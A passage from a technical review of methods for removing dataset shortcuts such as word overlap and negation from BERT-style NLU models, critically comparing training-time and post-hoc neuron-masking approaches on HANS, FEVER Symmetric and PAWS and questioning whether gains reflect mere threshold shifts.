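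On HANS, DeRC gains 10.3 points with BERT, about 1.5 points more than the end-to-end framework. It gains 4.6 points with RoBERTa, which has a much higher baseline. The table doesn't report variation across random seeds, so the small lead over the end-to-end framework may be noise.

DeRC's baseline scored 64.4% on FEVER Symmetric, which suggests that the study used version 2 of the dataset, so DeRC's 71.9% is not comparable with the end-to-end framework's score on version 1. DeRC improved on its baseline by 7.5 points, and the end-to-end framework improved on its own by 8.7.

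The 26-point gain on PAWS is doubtful. Wang, Wang and colleagues took BERT's 33.5% from Ghaddar's study, which used the 677 test pairs from Quora, but they list 8,000 pairs in their own PAWS test set. PAWS also has a part made from Wikipedia sentences, and one of their sample pairs, about a "Captain" that was broken up in 1762, doesn't read like a Quora question. If they tested on the Wikipedia part, the baseline comes from a different test set. The 20-point gain with RoBERTa is more reliable, assuming they ran that baseline themselves.

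The comparison with DePoE avoids this problem. Both methods use layer 4 and reach almost the same score on PAWS, but DePoE loses 11.3 points on QQP while DeRC loses 2.6. On FEVER, DePoE loses 7.9 points and DeRC gains 2.2. DePoE probably does worse because the layer-4 classifier, trained on every example, learns much of the task. Ghaddar and colleagues saw this on FEVER when they removed the weight that restrains their bias classifier. DePoE then removes all of that classifier's knowledge from the main model. In DeRC, the main classifier's weights determine how much layer 4 contributes, much as the learned factor $g$ does in learned-mixin, and this may preserve some of the useful knowledge.

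DePoE gained only 0.3 points on HANS with BERT, perhaps also because PoE works less well with a bias model not designed for the artifact. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), self-debiased PoE scored 59.8% on HANS, compared with 59.0% for ordinary training and 69.8% for PoE with a known-bias model. Earlier studies found gains of five to seven points for self-debiased PoE, so its performance seems to depend heavily on how the bias model is built.

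Wang, Wang and colleagues also checked which words the model attends to, using question pairs in which people had marked the words that justify the answer. Agreement with these markings rose from an F1 of 58.3 with BERT to 62.3 with DeRC. This is mild support at best, since researchers disagree about how far attention explains a prediction.

### Contrasting examples that share an artifact

Lyu and colleagues use a dedicated loss to change the representation. Their method, debiasing contrastive learning (DCT), gets its information about the artifact from a separate small BERT model rather than a low layer. Contrastive learning moves the vectors of some examples closer together and others further apart, and DCT chooses these examples so that the artifact is a poor predictor of which vectors move together and which move apart.

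For each training example, called the anchor, it makes two selections:

1. The positives, which should move closer, have the anchor's label. DCT draws them from examples on which the small model gives a wrong label a probability of at least 0.6, and takes the 150 whose vectors lie farthest from the anchor's.
2. The hard negative, which should move away, has a different label. DCT takes the example whose vector in the small model is nearest to the anchor's, and repeats the search with the small model's state after each epoch, because the artifacts it encodes change during training.

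If the anchor is a contradiction containing "not", a positive might be a contradiction with high word overlap and no negation, and the negative might be an entailment that also contains "not". Grouping the examples by "not" would then wrongly put the anchor with the negative and separate it from the positive.

With $z_i$ for the anchor's vector, $P$ for the positives and $N$ for the negatives, which also include a stored queue of other examples, the loss is

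$$L_{\text{DCT}} = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j\in P}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in N}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$, set to 0.04, controls how strongly the closest negatives dominate the sum. A second copy of the encoder computes the vectors $z_j$ and $z_k$. The total loss is 0.9 times the ordinary loss plus 0.1 times this one, so every example keeps its full weight in the ordinary loss.

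DCT raised HANS accuracy from 61.2% to 68.3% without changing MNLI accuracy (84.2%). PoE with the same small model came within about a point of DCT on HANS but lost accuracy on MNLI. On FEVER, DCT gained 6.7 points on version 1 of the symmetric set and 4.6 on version 2, again without losing in-distribution accuracy. Its main advantage over the weighting methods is therefore that it preserves in-distribution accuracy.

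Both selections contribute to the HANS score of 68.3%. The score fell to 65.9% with random positives, 65.8% with random negatives, and 63.2% with neither selection. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 also lowered it, to 64.9%. Lyu and colleagues used the setting with the best HANS score in each comparison, so 68.3% is probably somewhat inflated.

A probe, a classifier trained to detect the artifact from the model's vectors, detected overlap on MNLI with 88.8% accuracy in ordinary BERT, 92.4% after PoE and 85.4% after DCT. For negation words, DCT lowered the probe's accuracy from 85.4% to 80.3%. DCT therefore makes the artifact harder to detect, but most of the information about it remains in the representation.

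### Separate attention

READ, the residual attention debiasing method of Wang, Huang and colleagues, starts from the layers that the bias model and the main model share. In each BERT layer, a token's new vector is a weighted average of information from all the tokens. These attention weights come from comparing the token's "query" vector with the other tokens' "key" vectors. If BERT has learned to attend mostly to words that occur in both sentences, correcting the final probabilities may do little to change this.

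READ therefore gives the two models separate queries and keys in the layers they share, while the information being averaged stays the same. During training, the main model uses a mixture of its own attention $a_m$ and the bias model's attention $a_b$:

$$a_e = (1-\alpha)\,a_m + \alpha\,a_b, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

The training loss is the PoE loss on both models' predictions plus the bias model's ordinary loss. The PoE loss can't change the bias model's probabilities or its attention. At inference, the main model uses $a_m$ alone.

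The mixture works like DeRC's addition, since the main attention only has to supply what the bias attention doesn't. But the correction is small. If the main model would do best with a weight of 0.30 on a shared word and the bias model gives it 0.60, the main model's own attention only has to drop to about 0.27. Wang, Huang and colleagues also tried multiplying the two attention patterns, but training became unstable because tiny changes in the weight of an unimportant token could change the result a lot.

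The next table shows their averages over five runs. The QQP and PAWS columns give F1 scores, which can't be compared with the accuracies above. The BERT row comes from Xiong's study.

| Prediction | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric (version 1) | QQP (F1) | PAWS (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT-base | 84.8 | 60.2 | 87.0 | 57.7 | 88.4 | 44.0 |
| READ, main model alone | 79.6 | 73.1 | 79.2 | 68.7 | 84.5 | 46.7 |
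| READ, both models multiplied | 83.6 | 64.8 | 84.3 | 55.3 | 87.7 | 44.8 |

READ gains more on HANS and FEVER Symmetric than the end-to-end framework does, but it loses 5.2 points on MNLI and 7.8 on FEVER. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest using the product of both models where in-distribution accuracy matters more. The product loses most of the gain on HANS and does worse than ordinary BERT on FEVER Symmetric. The gain on PAWS is only 2.7 points, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

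It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the attention, because Wang, Huang and colleagues did not run the same PoE loss with ordinary attention. A mixture with $\alpha = 0.1$ seems too mild to explain a 13-point gain. Attention did shift on PAWS, though. BERT's CLS token gave a word found in only one sentence 0.25 percentage points less attention than a shared word, while READ's gave it 0.27 points more.

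The most interesting finding is that READ, which normally shares only a few bottom layers, still worked on HANS and PAWS when the bias model shared all 12 layers and so had as much capacity as the main model. This did not hold on FEVER Symmetric. The HANS and PAWS results fit the QQP probing results, where the artifact appeared at every layer, and suggest that a bias model doesn't have to be shallow if something else separates it from the main model.

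### Masking attention at random

*MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses no bias model. It addresses data with several artifacts, where removing a weak shortcut may leave the model relying more on a strong one. It trains two copies of BERT in turn.

The first copy, the source model, is trained on the ordinary loss plus the squared difference between its probabilities and the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues added the squared term to reduce overconfidence, and their source model was better calibrated than BERT on MNLI. It is less clear why the term should help, because the ordinary loss already penalizes confident errors more heavily than a squared difference does.

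The second copy, the target model, learns from the labels and from the source model's probabilities. During its training, Zhao and colleagues randomly mask some attention positions, about 20% for text, so that the target model can't always attend to the same words. An extra loss term pulls its attention on the remaining positions toward the source model's, which should keep it from relying on another strong shortcut. The masking doesn't depend on which tokens carry an artifact, so it also hides words that matter.

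MiMu raised HANS accuracy from 61.5% to 70.7%, while the source model alone reached 65.5%. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point on one part of the MNLI development data and rose by 0.4 points on the other.

The PAWS results are less favorable than Zhao and colleagues' description of them as balanced. MiMu raised BERT's accuracy on non-duplicates from 23.2% to 54.6% but lowered it on duplicates from 85.2% to 69.8%. Part of this change is a general shift toward answering "non-duplicate". If a model ignored its input, its two accuracies would add up to 100%, regardless of how often it gave each answer. The sum is 108% for BERT and 124% for MiMu, so MiMu distinguishes the pairs better. But in the same comparison, reweighting with a bias model built for overlap reaches 50.6% on non-duplicates and 89.2% on duplicates, a sum of 140%.

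### Other designs from 2025

*DBR* (2025) adds a training penalty that discourages the model from relying on shortcut tokens, and reports better out-of-domain results on three NLU tasks. *CURE* (2025) addresses shortcuts based on a concept rather than a word, as when most reviews on one topic are positive. It separates concept information from the rest of the content and controls how much of that information the classifier receives. It improved out-of-distribution accuracy by up to 5 points on IMDB and Yelp reviews. A large language model first has to annotate the concepts, so the method is not fully automatic, and it has not yet been broadly compared with other debiasing methods.

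InterpoLL has been tested more widely than the other newer designs. It mixes the vectors of biased examples with those of same-label examples that a weak model gets wrong. Korakakis and colleagues compared it with nine other methods on HANS and on a separate collection of stress tests for MNLI. The nine gained 7 to 10 points on HANS, but on the stress tests they scored between 61.9% and 63.1%, about the same as ordinary training (62.9%), while InterpoLL reached 66.5%. On GLUE-X, which tests models on data from other domains, InterpoLL raised average accuracy from 69.3% to 72.4%, while BERT trained with a frozen weak learner scored 69.5%.

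## How are biased neurons located and corrected after training?

All the methods so far act during training, so anyone with a biased model must fine-tune it again from the pre-trained weights. Post-hoc mitigation corrects the trained model. It searches for the neurons through which an artifact affects the predictions, then changes only those neurons or the weights that feed them. A neuron here is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector.

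One way to look for biased neurons is to train a probe for an artifact, such as word overlap, and rank the neurons by how much they help it. But Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, show that a model doesn't necessarily use the information it encodes. A neuron could track word overlap perfectly and have no influence on the predicted label. Testing for that influence requires changing the neuron's value and checking whether the prediction changes.

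### Causal mediation analysis

Causal mediation analysis divides a cause's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that doesn't. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a medical example. A drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug's direct effect is its own action on the disease, and its indirect effect runs through the aspirin. Researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but they can easily run the same input through a neural network again and change a single value inside it.

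Vig and colleagues used the method to study gender stereotypes in text-generating models. After "The nurse said that", a model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, so the total effect of the change is $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 93.

To measure one neuron's role, researchers keep the sentence about the nurse but set the neuron to the value it takes in the sentence about the man. The neuron's natural indirect effect (NIE) is the resulting relative change in the ratio. To measure the natural direct effect, they change "nurse" to "man" but keep the neuron at its original value.

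For a dataset artifact, the chain runs from the artifact (say, high word overlap) through a neuron to the predicted label.

### Measuring one neuron at a time

Sae Lim, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Natural Language Understanding*, applied this analysis to BERT-base models fine-tuned on MNLI, FEVER and QQP. Swapping one word, as in the nurse example, doesn't work here, because no such edit gives two unrelated sentences a high word overlap. They therefore create the biased state inside the network:

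1. Select validation examples that show the artifact strongly. For MNLI, these are 115 pairs above the 95th percentile of word overlap. For QQP, they are 64 pairs with very high overlap. For FEVER, they are 69 pairs whose claims contain no negation and at least two of the 50 two-word phrases most typical of the label "supports". The selection includes equal numbers from each class, so that the result doesn't simply represent one label.
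2. Run these examples through the model and average each neuron's activation at the CLS token. This gives a biased value $z_j^*$ for every neuron $j$.
3. Run an ordinary input $u$ through the model and record the output $y(u)$.
4. Run $u$ again with neuron $j$ set to $z_j^*$, let the later layers recompute, and record the new output.
5. Average the relative change over many inputs:

$$\mathrm{NIE}_j = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{y(u;\, z_j = z_j^*)}{y(u)} - 1\right]$$

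The formula leaves open which output $y$ stands for. For the overlap artifact, the natural choice is the probability of entailment.

Suppose a neuron's average activation is 0.9 on high-overlap pairs, but its activation is 0.1 on an ordinary pair. The model gives that pair an entailment probability of 0.20. Setting the neuron to 0.9 raises the probability to 0.23, a relative change of 0.15. On a second pair, the same intervention raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.63, a relative change of 0.05. Averaged over these two pairs, the NIE would be 0.10.

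The same increase of 0.03 counts three times as much on the first pair because the starting probability is lower. If the probability rose from 0.01 to 0.04, the relative change would be 3, so a few inputs with a starting entailment probability near zero could dominate the ranking. Vig and colleagues tried several other measures in their gender study, including plain differences in probability, and got similar patterns. Sae Lim and colleagues report only the relative change.

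A useful check was to repeat the analysis with averages from pairs with very low overlap. The top neurons had larger effects with the high-overlap averages, as expected if they respond to overlap and not just to any disturbance.

By their count, the 12 layers contain 82,944 neurons, or 6,912 per layer. This is nine times the 768 numbers in a BERT-base token vector, which is consistent with counting the queries, keys, values and other intermediate results in each layer. Testing all the neurons takes up to 12 hours per model on one GPU, while fine-tuning BERT-base takes up to three. At this size, correcting a finished model is therefore slower than fine-tuning a new one, but users can load the corrected weights into their existing software.

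### Masking and gradient unlearning

The first correction, causal-grounded masking, sets the 700 neurons with the highest effects to zero for every input and slightly enlarges the rest:

$$\hat z_i = \frac{m_i\, z_i}{p}, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if neuron } i \text{ is among the top 700} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the share of neurons that remain. It is about 99.2% over the whole network, so rescaling changes each value by less than 1%. Masking needs no training once the ranking exists.

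Setting neurons to zero could in principle strengthen the shortcut for some of them, because the ranking measures the effect of setting a neuron to its average value on biased inputs, not the effect of setting it to zero. For example, if a neuron's activation is usually around 0.4 and averages −0.2 on biased inputs, setting it to zero moves it toward the biased value.

Gradient unlearning changes weights instead. In a simple layer, neuron $j$ has the value $z_j = \theta_j^\top x$, where $x$ is the input to the layer and $\theta_j$ is the row of weights that feeds this neuron. Sae Lim and colleagues freeze all the other weights and update only the rows for the 700 selected neurons:

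$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j + \alpha\, \nabla_{\theta_j} L$$

The method adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, which raises the loss $L$ on examples called "advantaged samples". A bias model gets these examples right and the main model gets them wrong, and all of them come from the class on which the bias model does best.

If that class is entailment, one of these examples could be a high-overlap entailment pair that BERT has labeled neutral. Gradient unlearning then makes the correct label even less likely. This only makes sense if the selected weights mostly carry the link from overlap to entailment, so that weakening the link on these examples also weakens it on inputs where it leads to errors. Because the examples all have the same label, the update might just lower that label's score on every input.

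Both corrections require a known artifact, since someone has to choose the inputs for the biased average. Gradient unlearning also needs a bias model for that artifact. Sae Lim and colleagues used an overlap classifier like that of Clark and colleagues for MNLI and QQP, and a BERT-base model trained on claims alone for FEVER. They acknowledge that their method can't select examples for an unknown artifact, and suggest that a bias model trained on a small sample, as in the two-stage framework, might help.

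### Results on the three tasks

The table shows averages over five random seeds. The QQP and PAWS columns give macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, and the rest give accuracy in percent.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric v1 | Symmetric v2 | QQP (F1) | PAWS (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 82.6 | 59.4 | 85.1 | 54.8 | 61.5 | 90.8 | 31.9 |
| With masking | 80.9 | 64.1 | 83.1 | 53.6 | 60.5 | 88.2 | 39.1 |
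| With gradient unlearning | 81.7 | 62.4 | 84.4 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 89.7 | 37.7 |

Masking and unlearning both improve scores on HANS and PAWS, and Sae Lim and colleagues found these gains statistically significant. Masking produces larger gains but also reduces in-distribution accuracy more.

On HANS, masking raised accuracy on the misleading pairs for all three overlap rules. Accuracy rose from 43% to 60% for the broadest rule, from 8% to 19% for unbroken stretches of the premise, and from 12% to 30% for complete grammatical units. On the pairs where the rule gives the right answer, accuracy fell by 4 to 9 points.

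Some of the improvement on HANS could come from a general shift away from the answer "entailment". BERT-base gives that answer far too often on HANS, so lowering the entailment score on all inputs could raise accuracy without weakening the model's response to overlap. The MNLI results fit this explanation. The accuracy gap between entailment and the other two labels grew from 1.3 points in the original model to 9.0 with masking and 6.9 with unlearning. Sae Lim and colleagues don't report the simple baseline of subtracting a constant from the entailment score.

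The gain on PAWS is also less impressive than it looks. If 31.3% of the test pairs are paraphrases, as in PAWS overall, a model that always answered "non-paraphrase" would get a macro F1 of about 41, which is higher than either corrected model's score.

On FEVER, both corrections lowered accuracy in distribution and on both versions of the symmetric set. Sae Lim and colleagues suspect that strongly biased inputs are harder to identify for this task. Their selection rule may contribute, because it only covers phrases that signal "supports" and excludes claims with a negation. The analysis therefore omits "did not", the strongest sign of "refutes" in FEVER.

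### Which neurons, and how many?

To test whether the causal analysis matters, Sae Lim and colleagues applied both corrections to 700 randomly chosen neurons.

| Correction | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 59.4 |
| Masking, top 700 neurons | 80.9 | 64.1 |
| Masking, random neurons | 82.7 | 59.3 |
| Unlearning, top 700 neurons | 81.7 | 62.4 |
| Unlearning, random neurons | 82.4 | 59.9 |
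| Unlearning, top 700 neurons, random examples | 82.5 | 59.3 |

Masking random neurons has almost no effect on either dataset, so the choice of neurons matters. The last row shows that the choice of examples matters just as much for unlearning.

But the comparison doesn't prove that the selected neurons are specific to the artifact. On all three datasets, the neurons with the largest effects are concentrated in the last two layers, while the random neurons come from the whole network, so the selected neurons could simply be more influential. Masking them lowers MNLI accuracy by almost two points, so they also matter for the task. Random neurons from the last two layers would have been a stricter control.

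The analysis favors late layers because it changes activations only at the CLS token, and BERT's classifier reads that token's vector at the top layer. In an early layer, the information about overlap may still be in the vectors of the individual words, where changing the CLS token can't reveal it. The concentration in the last layers therefore need not conflict with the end-to-end framework, which looks for shortcuts at layer 3, because the artifact can be present early and still have its largest measured effect late. In a study of gender stereotypes in GPT-2, Vig and colleagues instead changed the activations at the word "nurse" itself, and found the strongest neuron effects in the word embeddings and the first layer.

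Sae Lim and colleagues chose to correct 700 neurons without using HANS. They required accuracy on the MNLI validation set to stay above 80%, compared with 81.8% for the original model, and 700 was the largest size they tested that met this condition with masking. They then used 700 for every task and for both corrections. The next table shows how accuracy depends on the number of neurons, using the MNLI test data and the unlearning strength from the main experiments.

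| Neurons changed | Masking: MNLI (%) | Masking: HANS (%) | Unlearning: MNLI (%) | Unlearning: HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.0 | 61.4 | 82.5 | 60.1 |
| 700 | 80.9 | 64.1 | 81.7 | 62.4 |
| 1,000 | 80.1 | 65.4 | 81.2 | 63.1 |
| 1,500 | 76.6 | 65.5 | 80.2 | 64.4 |
| 2,500 | 69.4 | 59.6 | 77.5 | 66.0 |
| 5,000 | 54.6 | 53.9 | 65.5 | 60.7 |
| 10,000 | 43.1 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 57.5 |

Masking 100 neurons, about 0.1% of the total, raises the HANS score by two points and lowers the MNLI score by 0.6. Masking more than 1,000 neurons lowers the MNLI score much further, with almost no additional gain on HANS.

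### Can neurons ranked one at a time be treated as a set?

The ranking comes from changing one neuron at a time, but the corrections change 700 at once. This is fine if the neurons act independently, but the gender study suggests that they don't. In GPT-2 small, the effects of all neurons measured separately add up to 4.0, while changing them all together has an effect of 112.3. In the largest GPT-2 model, the figures are 2.9 and 225.2.

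Part of this gap comes from measuring effects as ratios. If each of a thousand neurons raises a ratio by 0.4%, their separate effects add up to 4, but together they multiply the ratio by about 54. The rest probably comes from neurons that only have an effect in combination.

Such combinations can make the ranking misleading, because it measures whether a neuron can introduce the bias by itself, not whether removing the neuron takes the bias away. If a model predicts entailment when either of two neurons is high, raising one of them on an ordinary input is enough to produce the prediction, so both get high scores and masking removes both. If both have to be high, raising one alone changes nothing, so both get scores near zero and masking leaves the shortcut in place.

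Information may also be spread over many neurons. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that even randomly chosen neurons can predict complex grammatical categories well, which suggests that the network stores this information redundantly. Information about word overlap may be spread out in the same way, since overlap depends on two whole sentences.

Sae Lim and colleagues measured joint effects by setting increasing numbers of the top-ranked neurons to their biased values. The effect grew until it leveled off at around 10,000 neurons, or 12% of the total. Masking that many leaves the model with 43% accuracy on MNLI and about 51% on HANS, close to guessing. With this ranking, removing all the neurons that carry the measured effect would therefore leave no working model. Masking only 700 neurons is a compromise, and the HANS scores suggest that much of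 the shortcut remains.

Greedy selection would be a better way to build the set. It adds the neuron that contributes most given those already chosen, then tests all the remaining neurons again. Vig and colleagues did this for attention heads (the units that compute a layer's attention patterns), but found that it took too much computation for neurons. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads. At 12 GPU hours per round, choosing 700 neurons in BERT-base would take about 8,400 GPU hours, almost a year on one GPU.

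### NeuronTune

*NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) does not require naming the artifact. It examines only the vector that enters the model's final classifier and uses the model's mistakes to find the neurons to suppress.

The method needs labeled examples that the model hasn't seen in training. For each class $y$ and neuron $i$, it compares the size of the neuron's activation on examples of that class that the model gets wrong and on those it gets right:

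$$\delta_i^y = \mathrm{median}\big(|v_i| : \text{wrong}\big) - \mathrm{median}\big(|v_i| : \text{right}\big)$$

If $\delta_i^y$ is above zero for any class, the method sets the neuron to zero for all inputs. It then retrains only the final classifier, using equal numbers of examples from each class in the original training data. These steps can be repeated. To choose among the resulting models, Zheng and colleagues add up the absolute values of all the scores $\delta_i^y$ and prefer a high total, so this step doesn't need examples labeled with the artifact either.

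Suppose a neuron responds to word overlap. A biased model tends to misclassify contradictions with high overlap, so the neuron's median activation might be 0.8 on misclassified contradictions and 0.3 on the rest. The score is the difference, 0.5, and the method suppresses the neuron. A neuron that responds to "not" would pass the test for contradictions, because it is active on the ones the model gets right, but fail the test for entailments, where "not" leads to errors.

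The same test can also remove useful neurons. For example, a neuron may be active when two sentences contradict each other, and occasionally active by mistake. The model is likely to misclassify the entailments that mistakenly activate this neuron, so the neuron can get a positive score for entailment. Zheng and colleagues argue that, in a well-defined task, a neuron biased for one class can't be a core feature of another. That seems too strong, since even a good feature can cause some errors.

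Their theoretical claim is that NeuronTune brings a biased model closer to an unbiased one. They prove it for a linear model whose input has a core part, which determines the label apart from noise, and a spurious part, which agrees with the label with probability $p$. An unbiased model has weight 1 on the core part and 0 on the spurious part. Ordinary training instead gives the spurious part the weight

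$$s = \frac{(2p-1)\,\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

and the core part the weight $1-s$, where $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$ and $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$ are the variances of the noise in the two relationships. If $p$ is 0.95 and the core noise has ten times the variance of the spurious noise, $s$ is 0.82 and the core weight is 0.18. On an anti-biased example the two parts pull in opposite directions, and the result, $0.18 - 0.82 = -0.64$, has the wrong sign.

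According to the proof, NeuronTune raises the core weight to about 0.82 but leaves the spurious weight unchanged at 0.82. This brings the model closer to the unbiased one. On an anti-biased example, the core and spurious contributions now cancel, so the model's output is a tie instead of a wrong prediction.

The proof also relies on each neuron responding about equally to the core and spurious parts. The original model uses the same neurons, so its two weights should also be about equal, which contradicts the starting values of 0.18 and 0.82. Small differences between neurons could add up to a large one, but that could also happen after retraining. Zheng and colleagues conclude that their method is guaranteed to outperform ordinary training, which is more than this argument supports.

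Zheng and colleagues tested BERT on MNLI, where the misleading cue is negation, and on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic internet comments where the cue is any mention of a demographic group. They split each test set by label and by whether the cue is present, and reported accuracy on the group where the model did worst.

| Model | MNLI, worst group (%) | MNLI, average (%) | CivilComments, worst group (%) | CivilComments, average (%) |
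|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.9 | 82.4 | 57.4 | 92.6 |
| BAM | 70.8 | 80.3 | 79.3 | 88.3 |
| NeuronTune | 72.1 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 89.2 |

Much like self-debiasing, BAM gives more weight to training examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. NeuronTune does slightly better than BAM on both datasets, although the difference on MNLI is within BAM's variation between runs.

The 25-point gain on CivilComments comes mostly from retraining the classifier on balanced classes. When Zheng and colleagues did this without suppressing any neurons, worst-group accuracy reached 81.5%. On MNLI, the same retraining lowered worst-group accuracy to 63.4%, so the whole gain there comes from suppressing neurons.

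The method also depends on held-out data. When the first step used training examples instead, accuracy on the worst MNLI group fell to 42.0%, probably because the model had memorized many of them and its few remaining errors were little help in identifying the shortcut.

The selected neurons had to be suppressed completely in a test on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos. Accuracy on the worst group was 87.3% when their activations were set to zero, 71.5% when they were multiplied by 0.2, and 73.0% when they were left unchanged. This makes sense, because a classifier can offset the 0.2 scaling by learning a weight five times as large.

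Zheng and colleagues did not test NeuronTune on HANS, FEVER Symmetric or PAWS. Their MNLI result concerns negation, which a single word can signal, and does not show whether the method would also find neurons that respond to word overlap.

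## Do higher challenge scores mean that a model has dropped the shortcut?

Masking neurons after training may raise the HANS score partly by lowering the entailment score on every input, and methods that act during training could do the same. Most of the results so far are accuracies averaged over both labels, so they can't distinguish a model that has stopped relying on word overlap from one that has just become less likely to answer "entailment".

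### Moved threshold or better discrimination?

On HANS, a model in effect computes an entailment score for each sentence pair and answers "entailment" if the score exceeds a threshold. Ordinary BERT answers "entailment" far too often. Raising the threshold corrects many of these errors and makes some right answers wrong, but it doesn't change the scores. A model that had dropped the shortcut would more reliably score entailed pairs above non-entailed ones.

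*Learning from others' mistakes* reports HANS accuracy by label for BERT-base with a frozen BERT-Tiny as the bias model. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on those accuracies.

| Training | Entailed pairs (%) | Non-entailed pairs (%) | Separation $d$ | Accuracy at the best threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1 | 26.7 | 1.46 | 77 |
| PoE | 81.1 | 56.4 | 1.04 | 70 |
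| PoE plus ordinary loss | 94.5 | 41.4 | 1.38 | 75 |

The trade-off between the two labels is clearest for the broadest overlap rule, where PoE scored 71.9% on entailed pairs and 74.6% on non-entailed pairs. For ordinary training, the published breakdown lists 99.5% on the entailed pairs, but the average of 98.1% over the three rules implies about 96%. The same calculation gives about 52% on the non-entailed pairs. PoE therefore gained about 22 points on non-entailed pairs and lost about 24 on entailed pairs. For the two narrower rules, it gained 26 and 36 points on non-entailed pairs and lost 13 and 14 on entailed pairs.

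A gain that exceeds the loss doesn't prove that a model discriminates better either. Ordinary BERT's threshold is so low that almost all entailed pairs lie well above it, while many non-entailed pairs lie closer to it. Raising the threshold therefore corrects more answers than it spoils, at least at first. For the same reason, the sum of the two accuracies, which favored MiMu over BERT on PAWS, can rise even if the ranking of the pairs stays the same.

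Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, offers a way to separate the two effects. Assume that the scores of entailed and non-entailed pairs each follow a bell curve with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(a_E) + \Phi^{-1}(a_N)$$

where $a_E$ and $a_N$ are the accuracies on entailed and non-entailed pairs, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Moving the threshold changes both accuracies but leaves $d$ the same. For ordinary training the two terms are 2.08 and −0.62, so $d$ is 1.46. A threshold halfway between the averages would give 77% accuracy, compared with the 62.4% that BERT actually scores. PoE has a $d$ of only 1.04. By this estimate it separates the labels less well than ordinary training does, although its HANS score is six points higher.

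The estimate is rough, because real scores may not follow bell curves and a small change in an accuracy near 100% changes $d$ a lot. But Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues varied the threshold directly and found a similar effect. After ordinary training, BERT could separate entailed from non-entailed HANS pairs, but only with a very high threshold on the entailment probability. A second round of training, on forgettable examples, made 0.5 the best threshold. They describe this as better calibration, and the shift in threshold must account for some of their gain on HANS.

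They split the MNLI development set by label and by whether word overlap was above or below average, and the results also suggest a mixture of the two effects.

| Pairs | Ordinary training (%) | After forgettable examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, high overlap | 89.9 | 85.1 |
| Entailment, low overlap | 76.0 | 73.4 |
| Non-entailment, high overlap | 85.5 | 86.9 |
| Non-entailment, low overlap | 84.6 | 85.0 |

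The model lost 2.6 points on entailments with low overlap, as we would expect if it had become less likely to answer "entailment" in general. If it had only stopped relying on overlap, it should have improved on these examples, because the shortcut leads to the wrong answer there. It lost even more on entailments with high overlap, so it probably also relies on overlap a little less than before.

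On PAWS, the self-debiased reweighting method of Utama and colleagues raised F1 on non-duplicates from 17.6 to 69.9 but lowered F1 on duplicates from 48.7 to 43.7. If 31.3% of the pairs are paraphrases, these scores imply that the share of pairs the model labeled as duplicates fell from about 92% to about 38%. Labeling a random 38% of pairs as duplicates would score about 65 on non-duplicates and 34 on duplicates, so the debiased model does only a little better than random guessing at that rate.

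In the most extreme case, the PoE model that *Learning from others' mistakes* trained with a 41-million-parameter bias model scored 97% on the non-entailed pairs in HANS and 3% on the entailed ones. It had almost exactly reversed the original error without learning to tell the pairs apart.

A better threshold can still be useful if real inputs resemble the challenge set. But subtracting a constant from the entailment score would have the same effect without debiasing. A fair comparison would give the ordinary model this correction too, with the constant chosen on separate data. Another option is to report the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen entailed pair gets a higher entailment score than a randomly chosen non-entailed one. Ghaddar and colleagues give no results by label for the end-to-end framework, and its HANS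 score of 71.2% is below the 77% that moving the threshold might achieve, so part or all of the gain could have come from a threshold shift.

### Settings chosen on the challenge sets

Ghaddar and colleagues tuned their framework on HANS, FEVER Symmetric and PAWS, the same sets on which they report its results. They acknowledge that this isn't ideal, because it assumes some knowledge of the test data. Clark and colleagues had tuned the same way, as had *Learning from others' mistakes*. To reduce the problem, Ghaddar and colleagues used one configuration for all three tasks. They tried layers 2 to 5, thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9 for the bias model and thresholds of 0.5 to 0.7 for the main model, and chose layer 3, with a threshold of 0.8 for the bias model and 0.5 for the main model.

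Sharing one configuration across the three tasks does reduce the error from choosing thresholds that scored well by luck. A search in steps of 0.1 would have covered 36 combinations. Suppose all 36 were equally good and each average over six runs had a random error of about one point. The combination with the best score on a single task would appear about two points better than it is, while one chosen for its average over three tasks would appear only about 1.2 points better. Both errors are too small to explain gains of 9 to 13 points.

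The researchers still learned from the challenge sets which settings work. Without the weight that restrains the bias classifier, which amounts to setting the main model's threshold to 0, the HANS score fell from 71.2% to 64.6%. With the bias classifier's threshold at 1, so that no example was down-weighted in the main model's training, it fell to 62.8%, almost the same as after ordinary training. Someone with a new dataset and an unknown artifact has no challenge set for finding a good setting between those extremes.

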